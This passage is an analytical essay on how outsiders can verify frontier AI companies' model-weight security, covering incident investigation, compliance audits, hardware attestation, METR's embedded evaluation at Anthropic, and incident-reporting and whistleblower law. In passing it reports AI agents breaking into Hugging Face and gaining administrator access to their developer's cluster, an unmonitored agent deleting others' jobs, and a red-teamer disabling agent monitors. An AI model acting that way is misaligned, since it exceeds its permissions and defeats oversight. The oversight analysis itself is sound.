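| Companies report every theft | 52% | 17% |
| Thieves succeed against a non-compliant company in 50% of years | 57% | 4% |
| Compliant companies report 80% of thefts, others 10% | 50% | 62% |

The strength of a year without a reported theft as evidence that a company complies depends mostly on how often thieves succeed against a company that doesn't. If few people are both able and willing to steal a frontier model, a company with poor security will usually have a quiet year too, so a quiet year is weak evidence of compliance even if every theft is reported. If state hackers and criminals are constantly trying, it is stronger evidence. Nobody outside the companies and intelligence agencies has good figures for how often thieves succeed.

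The last row matters more for interpreting a reported theft. A company with good security probably also has better monitoring, so it may notice thefts that a careless company would miss. With the numbers in that row, a reported theft makes it more likely that the company was complying, because most thefts from careless companies are never discovered. The numbers are deliberately extreme, but some difference in detection rates is realistic, so the company that reports the most incidents isn't necessarily the least secure.

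### What would investigators need?

After an incident, investigators would have to establish what the attacker took and which promise covered it, then apply the framework's text as it read at the time of the incident. Most of the evidence is inside the company, and some of it may not last long.

Investigators would need records that go back well before the damage. OpenAI's agents left their first message on 12 May and got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, 60 days later. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the earliest records by then. Repairs can destroy evidence too. When OpenAI rebuilt the shared service in early July, it unintentionally cleared the agents' messages. It could still reconstruct the early events later, presumably from other records. A company that suspects a theft should copy its logs and settings before it fixes anything.

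Investigators would need records of which controls were on at each site that held the weights and when, which exceptions somebody had approved, and whether alarms went off that nobody followed up. They would also need the company's dated assessments of the model's abilities, to see which tier applied. If the company says that the attacker was out of scope, it should be able to show how it knows. Even then, blaming a state group is a poor excuse if the group used a simple method that any criminal could have copied.

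Outsiders may hold the decisive evidence. OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to fully understand the July attack. After a theft of weights, investigators might need logs from a cloud provider or a copy of the stolen file, which they could compare with the company's own versions to identify the model and estimate when it was stolen.

Finally, investigators would need permission to examine whether the company kept to its framework. OpenAI commissioned METR and Redwood Research to examine the July incident, and they produced a 91-page analysis. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period excludes the warning signs in May and the agents' administrator access to OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July. They studied how the models behaved, so even a flawless analysis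 would not have told the public whether OpenAI had kept to its framework.

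## Can outside auditors tell whether a company complies?

METR and Redwood Research studied how OpenAI's agents behaved but did not determine whether the company had followed its framework. In a compliance review, an outside party assesses whether a company has followed its own framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough to control the risks. A company that follows a weak framework would pass a compliance review but fail an adequacy review.

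### How a compliance review works

No single type of firm has all the skills a reviewer needs. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) have long experience with compliance work and confidential information, but they know little about frontier AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR know the models well but had never done a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues wrote. Security auditors can examine technical controls but may know less about corporate governance. Law firms are good at interviewing staff, but legal privilege may keep their findings confidential, which benefits the company more than the public. Homewood and colleagues therefore favour combinations, such as an accounting firm that subcontracts AI specialists.

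They sort the evidence a reviewer might see into four tiers. For a rule that two people must approve access to model weights, the tiers would work roughly like this:

- **Structural** evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows who is responsible for the rule.
- **Procedural** evidence, such as process documents and approval emails, shows that the rule exists and that people have used it.
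- **Operational** evidence comes from interviewing staff, sitting in on meetings or following a task from start to finish. An engineer might mention that colleagues switch the rule off during repairs.
- **Technical** evidence includes system logs and the reviewer's own tests. A log could show the day someone switched the rule off.

The reviewer also needs a way to grade what they find. They can grade each promise as the company wrote it, which is cheap and easy for outsiders to follow, but a promise to be "highly protected" leaves a lot to the reviewer's judgement. Alternatively, the company can first translate each promise into specific controls, and the reviewer can test a random selection of them. As a third method, the reviewer can score the company's processes on a five-step maturity scale, from improvised to continually improving, but a well-run process could score highly and still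 produce poor security.

A company can keep an outside review secret, announce only that it took place, or publish a summary or a detailed report. It can also give some readers more detail than others. For example, technology companies often advertise a security certificate but show the audit report only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three designs:

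| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four tiers |
| Grading | The framework as written | A short list of controls | A detailed list of controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
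| What customers, industry bodies and governments learn | Nothing more | A summary report | Detailed results |
| Effect of a bad result | No delay | Certain actions wait until the company complies in a few key areas | Certain actions wait until it complies in a wider set of key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

A company whose two-person rule had not been in force for months would probably pass the minimalist review, because board minutes and organisation charts are unlikely to mention the lapse. For weight security, that review would therefore be of little use except as practice for later ones. Homewood and colleagues think leading companies could carry out either of the first two designs at their first attempt and move towards the third later.

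### What could go wrong with a review

Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance, partly because people tend to work more carefully when they expect an audit. Reviewers may notice gaps that the company has overlooked, and employees sometimes tell them things they haven't told senior managers. Reviews also give the board a source of information other than management. Rivals benefit too, because some companies tie their own protections to what competitors do and now have little evidence about it.

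Preparing material for an outside reviewer can lead a company to find incidents it had missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins by its models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff assembling material for METR came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

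A review gives more people access to secrets, which is its most obvious danger. Homewood and colleagues cite research that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They recommend vetting reviewers, recording which files they open and keeping the most sensitive documents in a reading room. Reviews also take staff time, which a company can reduce by doing an internal review first.

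An audit may also reach the wrong conclusion. An auditor that wants to keep a large client has a reason to be lenient, especially if it sells that client other services. Employees may withhold information because they fear retaliation, or because a written record that they knew about a danger could be used against the company in court. Anonymous interviews and clear limits on confidentiality agreements would help employees speak openly.

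Vague promises are harder to deal with, because a reviewer can hardly fault a company for breaking a statement that it "may" consult outside experts. Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies state the conditions under which they will consult them, and that reviewers list any promises too vague to assess. The list seems especially valuable because a company could publish it without revealing anything about its security. But most of these remedies are voluntary, and a company with something to hide has the least reason to adopt them.

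### Five kinds of check

In the earlier example, a company keeps its model on 12 clusters and leaves the two-person rule off on one of them for 20 days. Whether an outsider would find out depends heavily on the kind of check.

| Check | What it could catch | What it could miss | Would it find the 20-day lapse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Late reports, missing approvals, contradictions between documents | Anything staff do differently from what the documents describe | Only if somebody wrote it down |
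| Standard security certification, such as ISO 27001 | Poor management of security in general | Dangers specific to model weights, and systems outside the certificate's scope | Probably not |
| Testing controls over a period, as in a SOC 2 Type II report | A control that worked for only part of the year | Weaknesses that none of the tested controls address | Perhaps, depending on the sample |
| Authorised attack exercise | Routes to the weights that nobody at the company had considered | Routes the testers did not try | Only if they attacked that cluster in those 20 days |
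| Embedded evaluators | Informal exceptions, ignored alarms, staff worries | Whatever a small team has no time to examine | Perhaps, if they saw the change or a colleague mentioned it |

Anthropic is already certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The certificate is decent evidence that the company takes security seriously and organises it sensibly. But it doesn't show that Anthropic could stop a criminal syndicate from stealing Claude, because the standard doesn't require a company to withstand any particular attacker.

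Testing over a period comes closest to what a list of controls requires. In a SOC 2 Type II report, an accounting firm examines whether controls worked over several months or a year, often by sampling. Suppose the auditor in the example checks the two-person rule on 40 randomly chosen cluster-days out of the year's 4,380. The auditor has only about a 17 per cent chance of checking at least one of the 20 bad days. Obtaining the complete history of the setting would be much better than taking a somewhat larger sample, because the auditor would then find the lapse as long as nobody had tampered with the log.

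An attack exercise can reveal weaknesses that no list of controls covers. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they might with a real model. METR concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to defeat. The exercise concerned misbehaving AI rather than weight theft, but a test of weight security would also raise the question of how closely the testers' situation resembles a real thief's.

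A few failed attacks are weak evidence that a company's model weights are secure. Suppose testers make ten independent attempts to steal the weights and all ten fail. If each attempt had a 26 per cent chance of success, all ten would still fail about 5 per cent of the time (0.74^10), so the true success rate could be as high as 26 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To bring that limit below 5 per cent, the company would need 59 failures in a row. At RAND's upper estimate of $1 million for one criminal syndicate's operation, 59 realistic attempts could cost $59 million.

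The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and as skilful as real attacks. A company learns little more from ten attempts by one team using the same trick than from one attempt. But a single success proves that a route to the weights exists, so attack exercises are much better for exposing bad security than for certifying that security is good.

### Can a machine prove what it is running?

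An auditor can visit a cloud provider's data centre but cannot watch every machine in it. Hardware attestation offers a partial substitute, by which a computer proves to someone elsewhere what software it is running. For an AI company that keeps its weights encrypted, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the processor.
2. When the machine starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads. Changing the software changes the fingerprint.
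3. The AI company sends a fresh random number. The processor signs the number together with the fingerprint, so nobody can pass off an old answer as a new one.
4. The company checks the signature with the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with its list of approved software. If both are in order, it sends the key that unlocks the weights, and the processor keeps them encrypted in memory while the model runs.

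The signed answers could show an auditor that the company released its weights only to machines running approved software. If the hardware works as designed, even the cloud provider's administrators cannot read the weights from memory. This would address much of the concern about providers' staff in the dispute over Anthropic's cloud copies.

But attestation cannot show that the approved software is free of flaws, or that there isn't another, unprotected copy of the weights somewhere. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server's memory extract secret keys and forge attestations, using equipment that costs under $1,000. Intel and AMD, which make the processors, consider such physical attacks outside what their products are designed to stop. In Oliver Habryka's scenario, an executive at a cloud company gives a team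 physical access to the machines. Attestation would therefore need to be combined with locked server cages, cameras or similar protection, which an auditor would have to inspect in person. Anthropic does not seem to have said publicly whether all its cloud partners run Claude with attestation.

### Anthropic's two review clauses

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers outside review in two parts. The first is a roughly annual outside review of whether the company has followed the policy's "main procedural commitments". The reviewer might check that Risk Reports came out on time, that at least 200 employees received the unredacted version, and that the board got quarterly updates on suspected breaches. The reviewer would not have to find out whether a criminal could steal the model weights.

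Anthropic does not define which commitments are the "main" ones. The clause also doesn't require the company to publish the result, name the reviewer or delay anything after a bad finding. Homewood and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic had already promised such reviews, so at least one should have taken place by now. One may well have, but Anthropic does not seem to have published it by early December 2026.

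The second clause, on external review of Risk Reports, goes further into substance. Reviewers receive the report with almost nothing removed, within a week of its submission to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, where they disagree and whether the public redactions are reasonable. A reviewer could say, for example, that the section on weight security does not support its conclusion. But the clause gives reviewers only the report and some answers to their questions, with no right to inspect systems or try to break in.

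This fuller review is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits so much that an outside researcher could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic itself concludes that it has crossed the automated-research threshold. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that the public version omits that much.

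The second condition makes sense, because readers have less need for a reviewer with special access when they can see the evidence themselves. The first leaves a large gap. If no model in a Risk Report had crossed the research threshold, Anthropic could redact everything about weight security without having to show the redacted material to an outsider.

An outsider who thinks a model has crossed the threshold cannot start a review either. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote in November that Anthropic seemed to her to have already crossed it. Anthropic's statement to investors that month relied on future models, so the company could argue that the duty begins only when a Risk Report covers one of them.

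Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to close the gap by requesting a review of all or part of any Risk Report. It had not requested one for the August report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. The Trust must also approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, which makes it harder for management to pick friendly ones.

### What METR reviewed

Anthropic has sought more outside review than these conditions require. METR (2025) saw redacted and unredacted drafts of the company's pilot report on the danger that its models might sabotage its work, and METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR was more critical of the February 2026 Risk Report. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.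 METR also published an updated version of the review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's text. By criticising Anthropic in public and getting a revision, METR did at least part of what an auditor should do.

METR published two reviews of the August Risk Report. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers describe their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions at its request.

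The second covered automated research and drew on much more evidence. METR spent 11 weeks on the wider investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed Anthropic's researchers. It estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8.

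Access to the private Risk Report also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly only that the speed-up was below a factor of two, while its private report put the central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with the company's best estimate, but only someone with both versions could have noticed that it sounded more certain than the company was.

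Neither review tested weight security. The table of contents of Anthropic's August report lists a subsection on model weight security in an appendix to the misalignment section, so Jurkovic and colleagues may have read the company's description of its controls, but they could not have learned from that description whether the controls worked. The other review measured the speed of research. METR's agreement that catastrophic risk was low is therefore not evidence that Anthropic met its security tier.

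### Evaluators with desks and laptops

Amodei proposed in September 2026 that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that METR was its first evaluator with access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

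Employee-level access is the highest of three levels that Anthropic gives outside evaluators, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval.

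The terms of METR's work for Anthropic have changed a lot in a short time:

| METR's work | What METR could use | What Anthropic could remove before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section, published 20 October | The internal Risk Report | Anything, including the whole review |
| Assessment of research speed, published 5 November | The private Risk Report, internal data and interviews | Any non-public information, though METR could say that it had done so |
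| Embedded team, announced 15 October | Internal tools and systems, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do | Customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture |

The November assessment appeared after the embedded team had started, but it was done under an earlier agreement with weaker terms. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could share its overall conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what was driving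 the speed-up would help others go faster and so increase the risks METR worried about.

That is a good reason to keep the details from competitors, and there is a similar reason to withhold details of weight security, which could help a thief. But readers then can't assess the evidence themselves and must decide how far to trust METR. Under the new terms, METR can also explain what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees, so readers could at least learn of a redaction that METR considered unreasonable.

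The team's size is a more practical limit. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators keep permanent inspectors in the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. He says six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. John Strand, who owns another security firm, welcomed the arrangement without raising that concern. Krell is probably right that six people cannot examine the whole company, but they could still choose to examine something as narrow as the list of people who can access the weights.

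It is unclear whether outside auditors will check how well Anthropic protects its model weights. METR may publish assessments of the company's risks, incidents and safety practices, and these could cover weight security. But METR's expertise is mainly in evaluating models, and a serious check of the ASL-3 protections would also need people who know how to break into data centres. The embedded team had apparently published nothing on weight security by early December.

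### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that OpenAI has said it will let third parties evaluate its models, but OpenAI does not seem to have published terms as detailed as Anthropic's. Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call for a slower pace but does not seem to have announced an embedded team.

Both companies have given outsiders access for other purposes. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, which assessed the risk that AI agents working inside these companies could start operating without permission. METR reported that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The pilot is valuable because METR assessed four rivals on the same questions.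 But it assessed risk, and a company's result doesn't show whether the company followed its own framework.

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI also promises independent audits of its security controls. These audits would test the security of model weights more directly than any evaluation of a model. Neither OpenAI nor Google seems to have published a review of whether it complies with its whole framework.

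### Who pays the auditor?

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator before it named METR, and it pays Accenture for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

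Clients normally pay their auditors, and a reputable firm has a lot to lose from a dishonest report. The joint business between Accenture and Anthropic is a greater worry, because if Accenture found that Anthropic had neglected a security control, publishing the finding could make it harder for Accenture to sell services built on Claude. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it may still have a reason to be lenient.

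Anthropic's rules for reviewers of Risk Reports are stricter in one respect. A reviewing organisation may not have any financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the review may not have close personal relationships with Anthropic's staff. If a joint business counts as a financial interest, Accenture could not be the compulsory reviewer of a Risk Report, even though it can work inside the company.

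Anthropic has discussed pilots in which nonprofits use their own funding. These evaluators would not rely on the company for fees, but they may be unable to work without access, which the company can decline to renew. However, METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public several times and been invited back, which is fairly good evidence that neither side treats access as a reward for praise. A regulator or an industry fund could remove more of the pressure to please the company by choosing and paying the auditors.

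### Audits a company cannot refuse

In late September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. According to Anthropic, they pledged to partner with independent external "auditors or evaluators". Under that wording, a company could hire an evaluator to test a new model and say that it had kept the pledge, even if no one checked whether it follows its framework or how it protects its model weights.

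Illinois' audits will be harder to avoid, because the law will require covered companies to commission an independent audit every year from 2028. But the auditor will have to work largely from the company's own framework, and if the wording is vague, there will be much less to test. Anthropic's audit would presumably cover its Frontier Compliance Framework and might not cover the promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

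Auditors also lack an agreed standard for how thorough an audit should be. One might read policies for a week and another might spend months testing systems, and both could report that the company complies. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, one of Homewood's co-authors, and others proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to show this difference. The lowest is an audit limited in time and scope, and the highest involves continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A reader who saw the level next to the verdict would know whether the auditor could have found a rule that was off for 20 days.

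## What would public disclosure and insiders reveal?

An auditor who samples a few days of records can easily miss that a rule was off for 20 days, but the engineers who run the servers may know about it the same afternoon. Whether anyone outside the company finds out depends on what the company publishes and whether its staff can safely speak up.

### What readers can check

Anthropic probably publishes more about how it protects model weights than its main rivals do. Its February 2026 Risk Report gives an overview of these protections and a list of "notable security controls". The word "notable" suggests that the list is incomplete, so a reader can't tell whether Anthropic lacks an unlisted control or just didn't mention it.

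By the time of the August report, Anthropic had an internal model, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. thezvi thinks the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad and objects that Anthropic still protected model weights only at the ASL-3 level, which does not cover state hackers.

The table sorts some of Anthropic's security claims from 2025 and 2026 by what an outsider can do with them.

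| Claim or passage | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic holds an ISO 27001 certificate | Check the certificate and which systems it covers |
| It protects weights at the ASL-3 level | Compare the wording with earlier documents, but not with the servers |
| Two people must approve access to the weights, and a limit slows outgoing data | Take it on trust |
| Contractors who misused its models in spring 2026 took no weights | Take it on trust, unless a stolen copy turns up |
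| One appendix of the February report | Nothing, because Anthropic redacted even the title |
| One incident in the August report | Learn that it happened, but not what it was |

Anthropic's policy allows redactions for reasons that include legal concerns, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. The company must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason. For its pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic (2025) showed the redacted text to METR and an internal team and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. For the February report, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages that the public version omits. Neither review was about the security of model weights.

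In August, Anthropic also had its own model Mythos 5 review a draft of the report, with access to internal messages, documents and code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the review criticised the company for fully redacting one of the incidents most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report without changing it. A company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, but this review criticised the company and drew on material that readers couldn't see.

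OpenAI has described its weight security more briefly. Its August 2025 safety report on GPT-5 listed access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data and monitoring, without saying how strict any of them were. Its later account of the Hugging Face incident revealed much more, but about one attack rather than the company's usual defences. Google DeepMind's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro concentrated on whether the model had reached the company's capability thresholds. Google recommends a security level for each threshold, so readers can work out the recommended level for the model's weights, but not the actual one.

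### Goals that the company grades itself

Anthropic also redacts parts of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, though all full-time employees can read the complete version. On the public page, Anthropic (2026) logs every change to its goals and grades its own progress.

One of Anthropic's goals was to explore how it could do its research under extreme security, on networks cut off from the outside world. In May 2026 it moved the deadline from 15 May to 30 September so that the same people could work on more ordinary improvements. In October it said it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal. It had built prototypes to measure how much such an environment would slow its work, but had not focused on matching physical security. A stricter grader might have called the goal partly achieved. A companion project produced a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set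 of weights, and Anthropic graded that goal as broadly achieved "in full".

Anthropic has also dropped some goals. It decided not to set a new goal on data retention because it thought other internal processes would advance the work. It retired a goal on alignment and admitted that it had tested its alignment arguments less than it had intended. Anthropic is fairly candid in these notes, and readers can see which deadlines moved and what the company left out.

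A goal is easier to grade fairly if the company sets a specific test in advance. One of Anthropic's goals was for its automated system to beat its public bounty programme at finding ways around its safeguards. Anthropic compared the system with the best human submissions on eight questions and three generations of filters, and the system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. The main security goal, due in July 2027, is much looser. Anthropic wants to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of improvements, and it alone will decide whether it has.

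### What companies have admitted

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and disclosed four shortfalls, all in how it tested models. It had completed evaluations late, left out basic techniques, and replaced some of the specified tests of a model's autonomy without updating the policy. In one area, it had also not designed its tests to establish the safety margin the policy required to allow for a sixfold scaling-up of the model. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case. It also changed the policy to extend the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that staff would not rush them. The longer interval may have improved the tests, but it also made the policy easier to comply with.

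In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a much more serious failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging that would have flagged suspicious conversations for review. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worried about.

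Anthropic later had a model search the conversations. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 came from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, but that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

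This looks like a substantive breach of the ASL-3 standard against misuse. Version 2.2 of the policy let Anthropic relax its filters for trusted users if other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and logging, gave equivalent assurance. Here the vetting was weak and the flagged traffic never reached a reviewer. Anthropic does not seem to have said publicly whether it considers the gap non-compliance.

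The gap was still open in February, when Anthropic published its first Risk Report and rated the risk "very low". It has since raised that rating to "low" because the report had not considered the feedback platforms. A company can therefore publish an honest report that is wrong about its own protections. The same could happen with weight security if the company overlooked a place where a copy of the weights was stored.

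Anthropic learned of some other failures partly by luck. It discovered only through an outside tip that a few contractors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The company then contained the problem within 90 minutes, but that route to the models had been open for several weeks. In another case, described by thezvi, an employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent could start other agents that acted without asking permission, and staff noticed only after it had apparently accidentally deleted other people's jobs.

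Companies have therefore reported substantive failures in their safeguards against misuse and their monitoring of AI agents, but none seems to have announced that it fell short of a security tier for model weights. This could mean that none has fallen short, or that such failures are harder to notice and more embarrassing to admit.

OpenAI's record gives some reason to suspect the second explanation. In early 2023 a hacker got into its internal messaging system and stole details of how its technology was designed. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, so the incident doesn't show whether the weights were secure. Executives told staff and the board that April but did not tell the public, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer data and probably had no link to a foreign government. The public learned of the theft only because people familiar with it told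 The New York Times, which reported it in July 2024.

Voluntary accounts also leave out what the company hasn't thought to look for or doesn't want to discuss. After Anthropic reported three break-ins by its models in July 2026, the office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman, asked in a follow-up letter whether the company could now affirm that there had been no others. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth. The office also asked which internal systems a compromised model could reach, which is close to asking whether it could reach the weights. Anthropic has since said it will regularly publish findings about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. Similar criteria for missing security controls would be useful because they would leave the company less room to decide case by case what to disclose.

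### When must a company report an incident?

Four sets of rules could require a company to report the theft of a model's weights.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", including theft of weights that results in death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; urgent cases go to a suitable authority, such as the police | No, only an anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
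| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same incidents | 72 hours, or 24 in urgent cases | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | No, only general annual reports |
| The EU's Code of Practice | A serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach such as theft of weights | 5 days for such a breach, 2 to 15 days for other incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not normally |
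| US securities rules for listed companies | A cybersecurity incident that is material to investors | Four business days after the company decides that it is material | The SEC, in a public filing | Yes, though the US Attorney General can delay it for security reasons |

SB 53 requires a company to report stolen weights only if the theft results in death, injury, or another catastrophe that the act covers, such as a billion dollars in damage. If a criminal copied the weights and sold them, the company could know about the theft and still have no duty to tell California. By the time anyone was harmed, it might be impossible to trace the harm to the stolen model.

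New York's original RAISE Act was broader. It covered theft of model weights and critical failures of technical controls, even without injuries, if they gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amendments replaced this with a definition like California's. The EU's Code is the most useful of the four for detecting a broken security tier, because a signatory must report a theft while the authorities can still respond.

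Only the securities rules would quickly inform the public. They have applied to Anthropic since its listing in November 2026, and they cover systems that a company uses as well as those it owns, so a theft from a cloud provider could count. The theft of Anthropic's newest model would almost certainly be material to its investors, but the theft of an old model might not be, even if its weights could still help someone make a weapon.

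These rules generally wouldn't require a company to report that the two-person rule was off for 20 days if nobody got in. The company might still have to publish the lapse under its own policy, but first someone inside would have to recognise it as a breach.

### An engineer finds that the rule is off

In the example from the earlier sections, someone switched the two-person rule off on one of 12 clusters on 3 June. Suppose that another engineer notices two days later, and that the company has reporting procedures like those in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy. The report could stop at any of these stages:

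1. **The engineer tells a manager.** The manager has the rule switched back on and considers the matter closed. This is good for security, but nobody has recorded a breach.
2. **The engineer files a formal report.** It can go to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. It can be anonymous, though if only four people work on the cluster, colleagues may guess who wrote it.
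3. **The company investigates.** Anthropic makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for implementing the policy, interpreting it and dealing with reports that the company broke it. An officer who decides that the policy allowed a temporary repair can close the case.
4. **The board hears of it.** Directors receive quarterly updates on all such reports, including unsubstantiated ones. If the company finds that a report is true and involves a material safety risk, it must tell them promptly.
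5. **The public may hear of it.** The company "may provide public notice" of a serious case but does not have to. It must include noteworthy departures in its next Risk Report, but it decides which ones are noteworthy. If the last report came out on 1 June, the next might not appear until 1 December.

The fourth stage is a useful safeguard because managers can't keep an unwelcome report from the board by calling it unsubstantiated. But a summary of a dozen reports might describe this one as "temporary maintenance exception, resolved", and a director would have little reason to ask more.

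Anthropic expanded its reporting channels in February 2026 and now lets employees ask informally whether something might violate the policy, which should help with ambiguous cases like a repair. Anthropic also promises to protect people who report from retaliation, but that promise is part of a voluntary policy, so a statute would probably better protect an engineer who loses their job for reporting.

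### Whom does the law protect?

SB 53 protects employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell the California Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reports and monthly updates on the investigation of those reports. If the company retaliates, the employee can sue and recover legal fees.

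The engineer who found the missing rule might not qualify, because maintaining servers may not count as managing catastrophic risk. But California's general whistleblower law covers all employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of law. So it matters which document contains the two-person rule. If it is in the company's SB 53 framework, switching it off violates a statute, and the engineer can report it to the state under the general law. If it is only in a voluntary policy such as Anthropic's RSP, the engineer would have to argue that the company had misled someone or created a danger to the public.

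The stock market listing gives Anthropic's employees another route. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a listed company may not punish an employee for reporting what they reasonably believe is securities fraud, even if they report it only to a supervisor. If the company had told investors that two people approve every access to the weights, the engineer might reasonably believe it had committed such fraud. An employee who goes to the SEC can also receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects if the penalties exceed $1 million.

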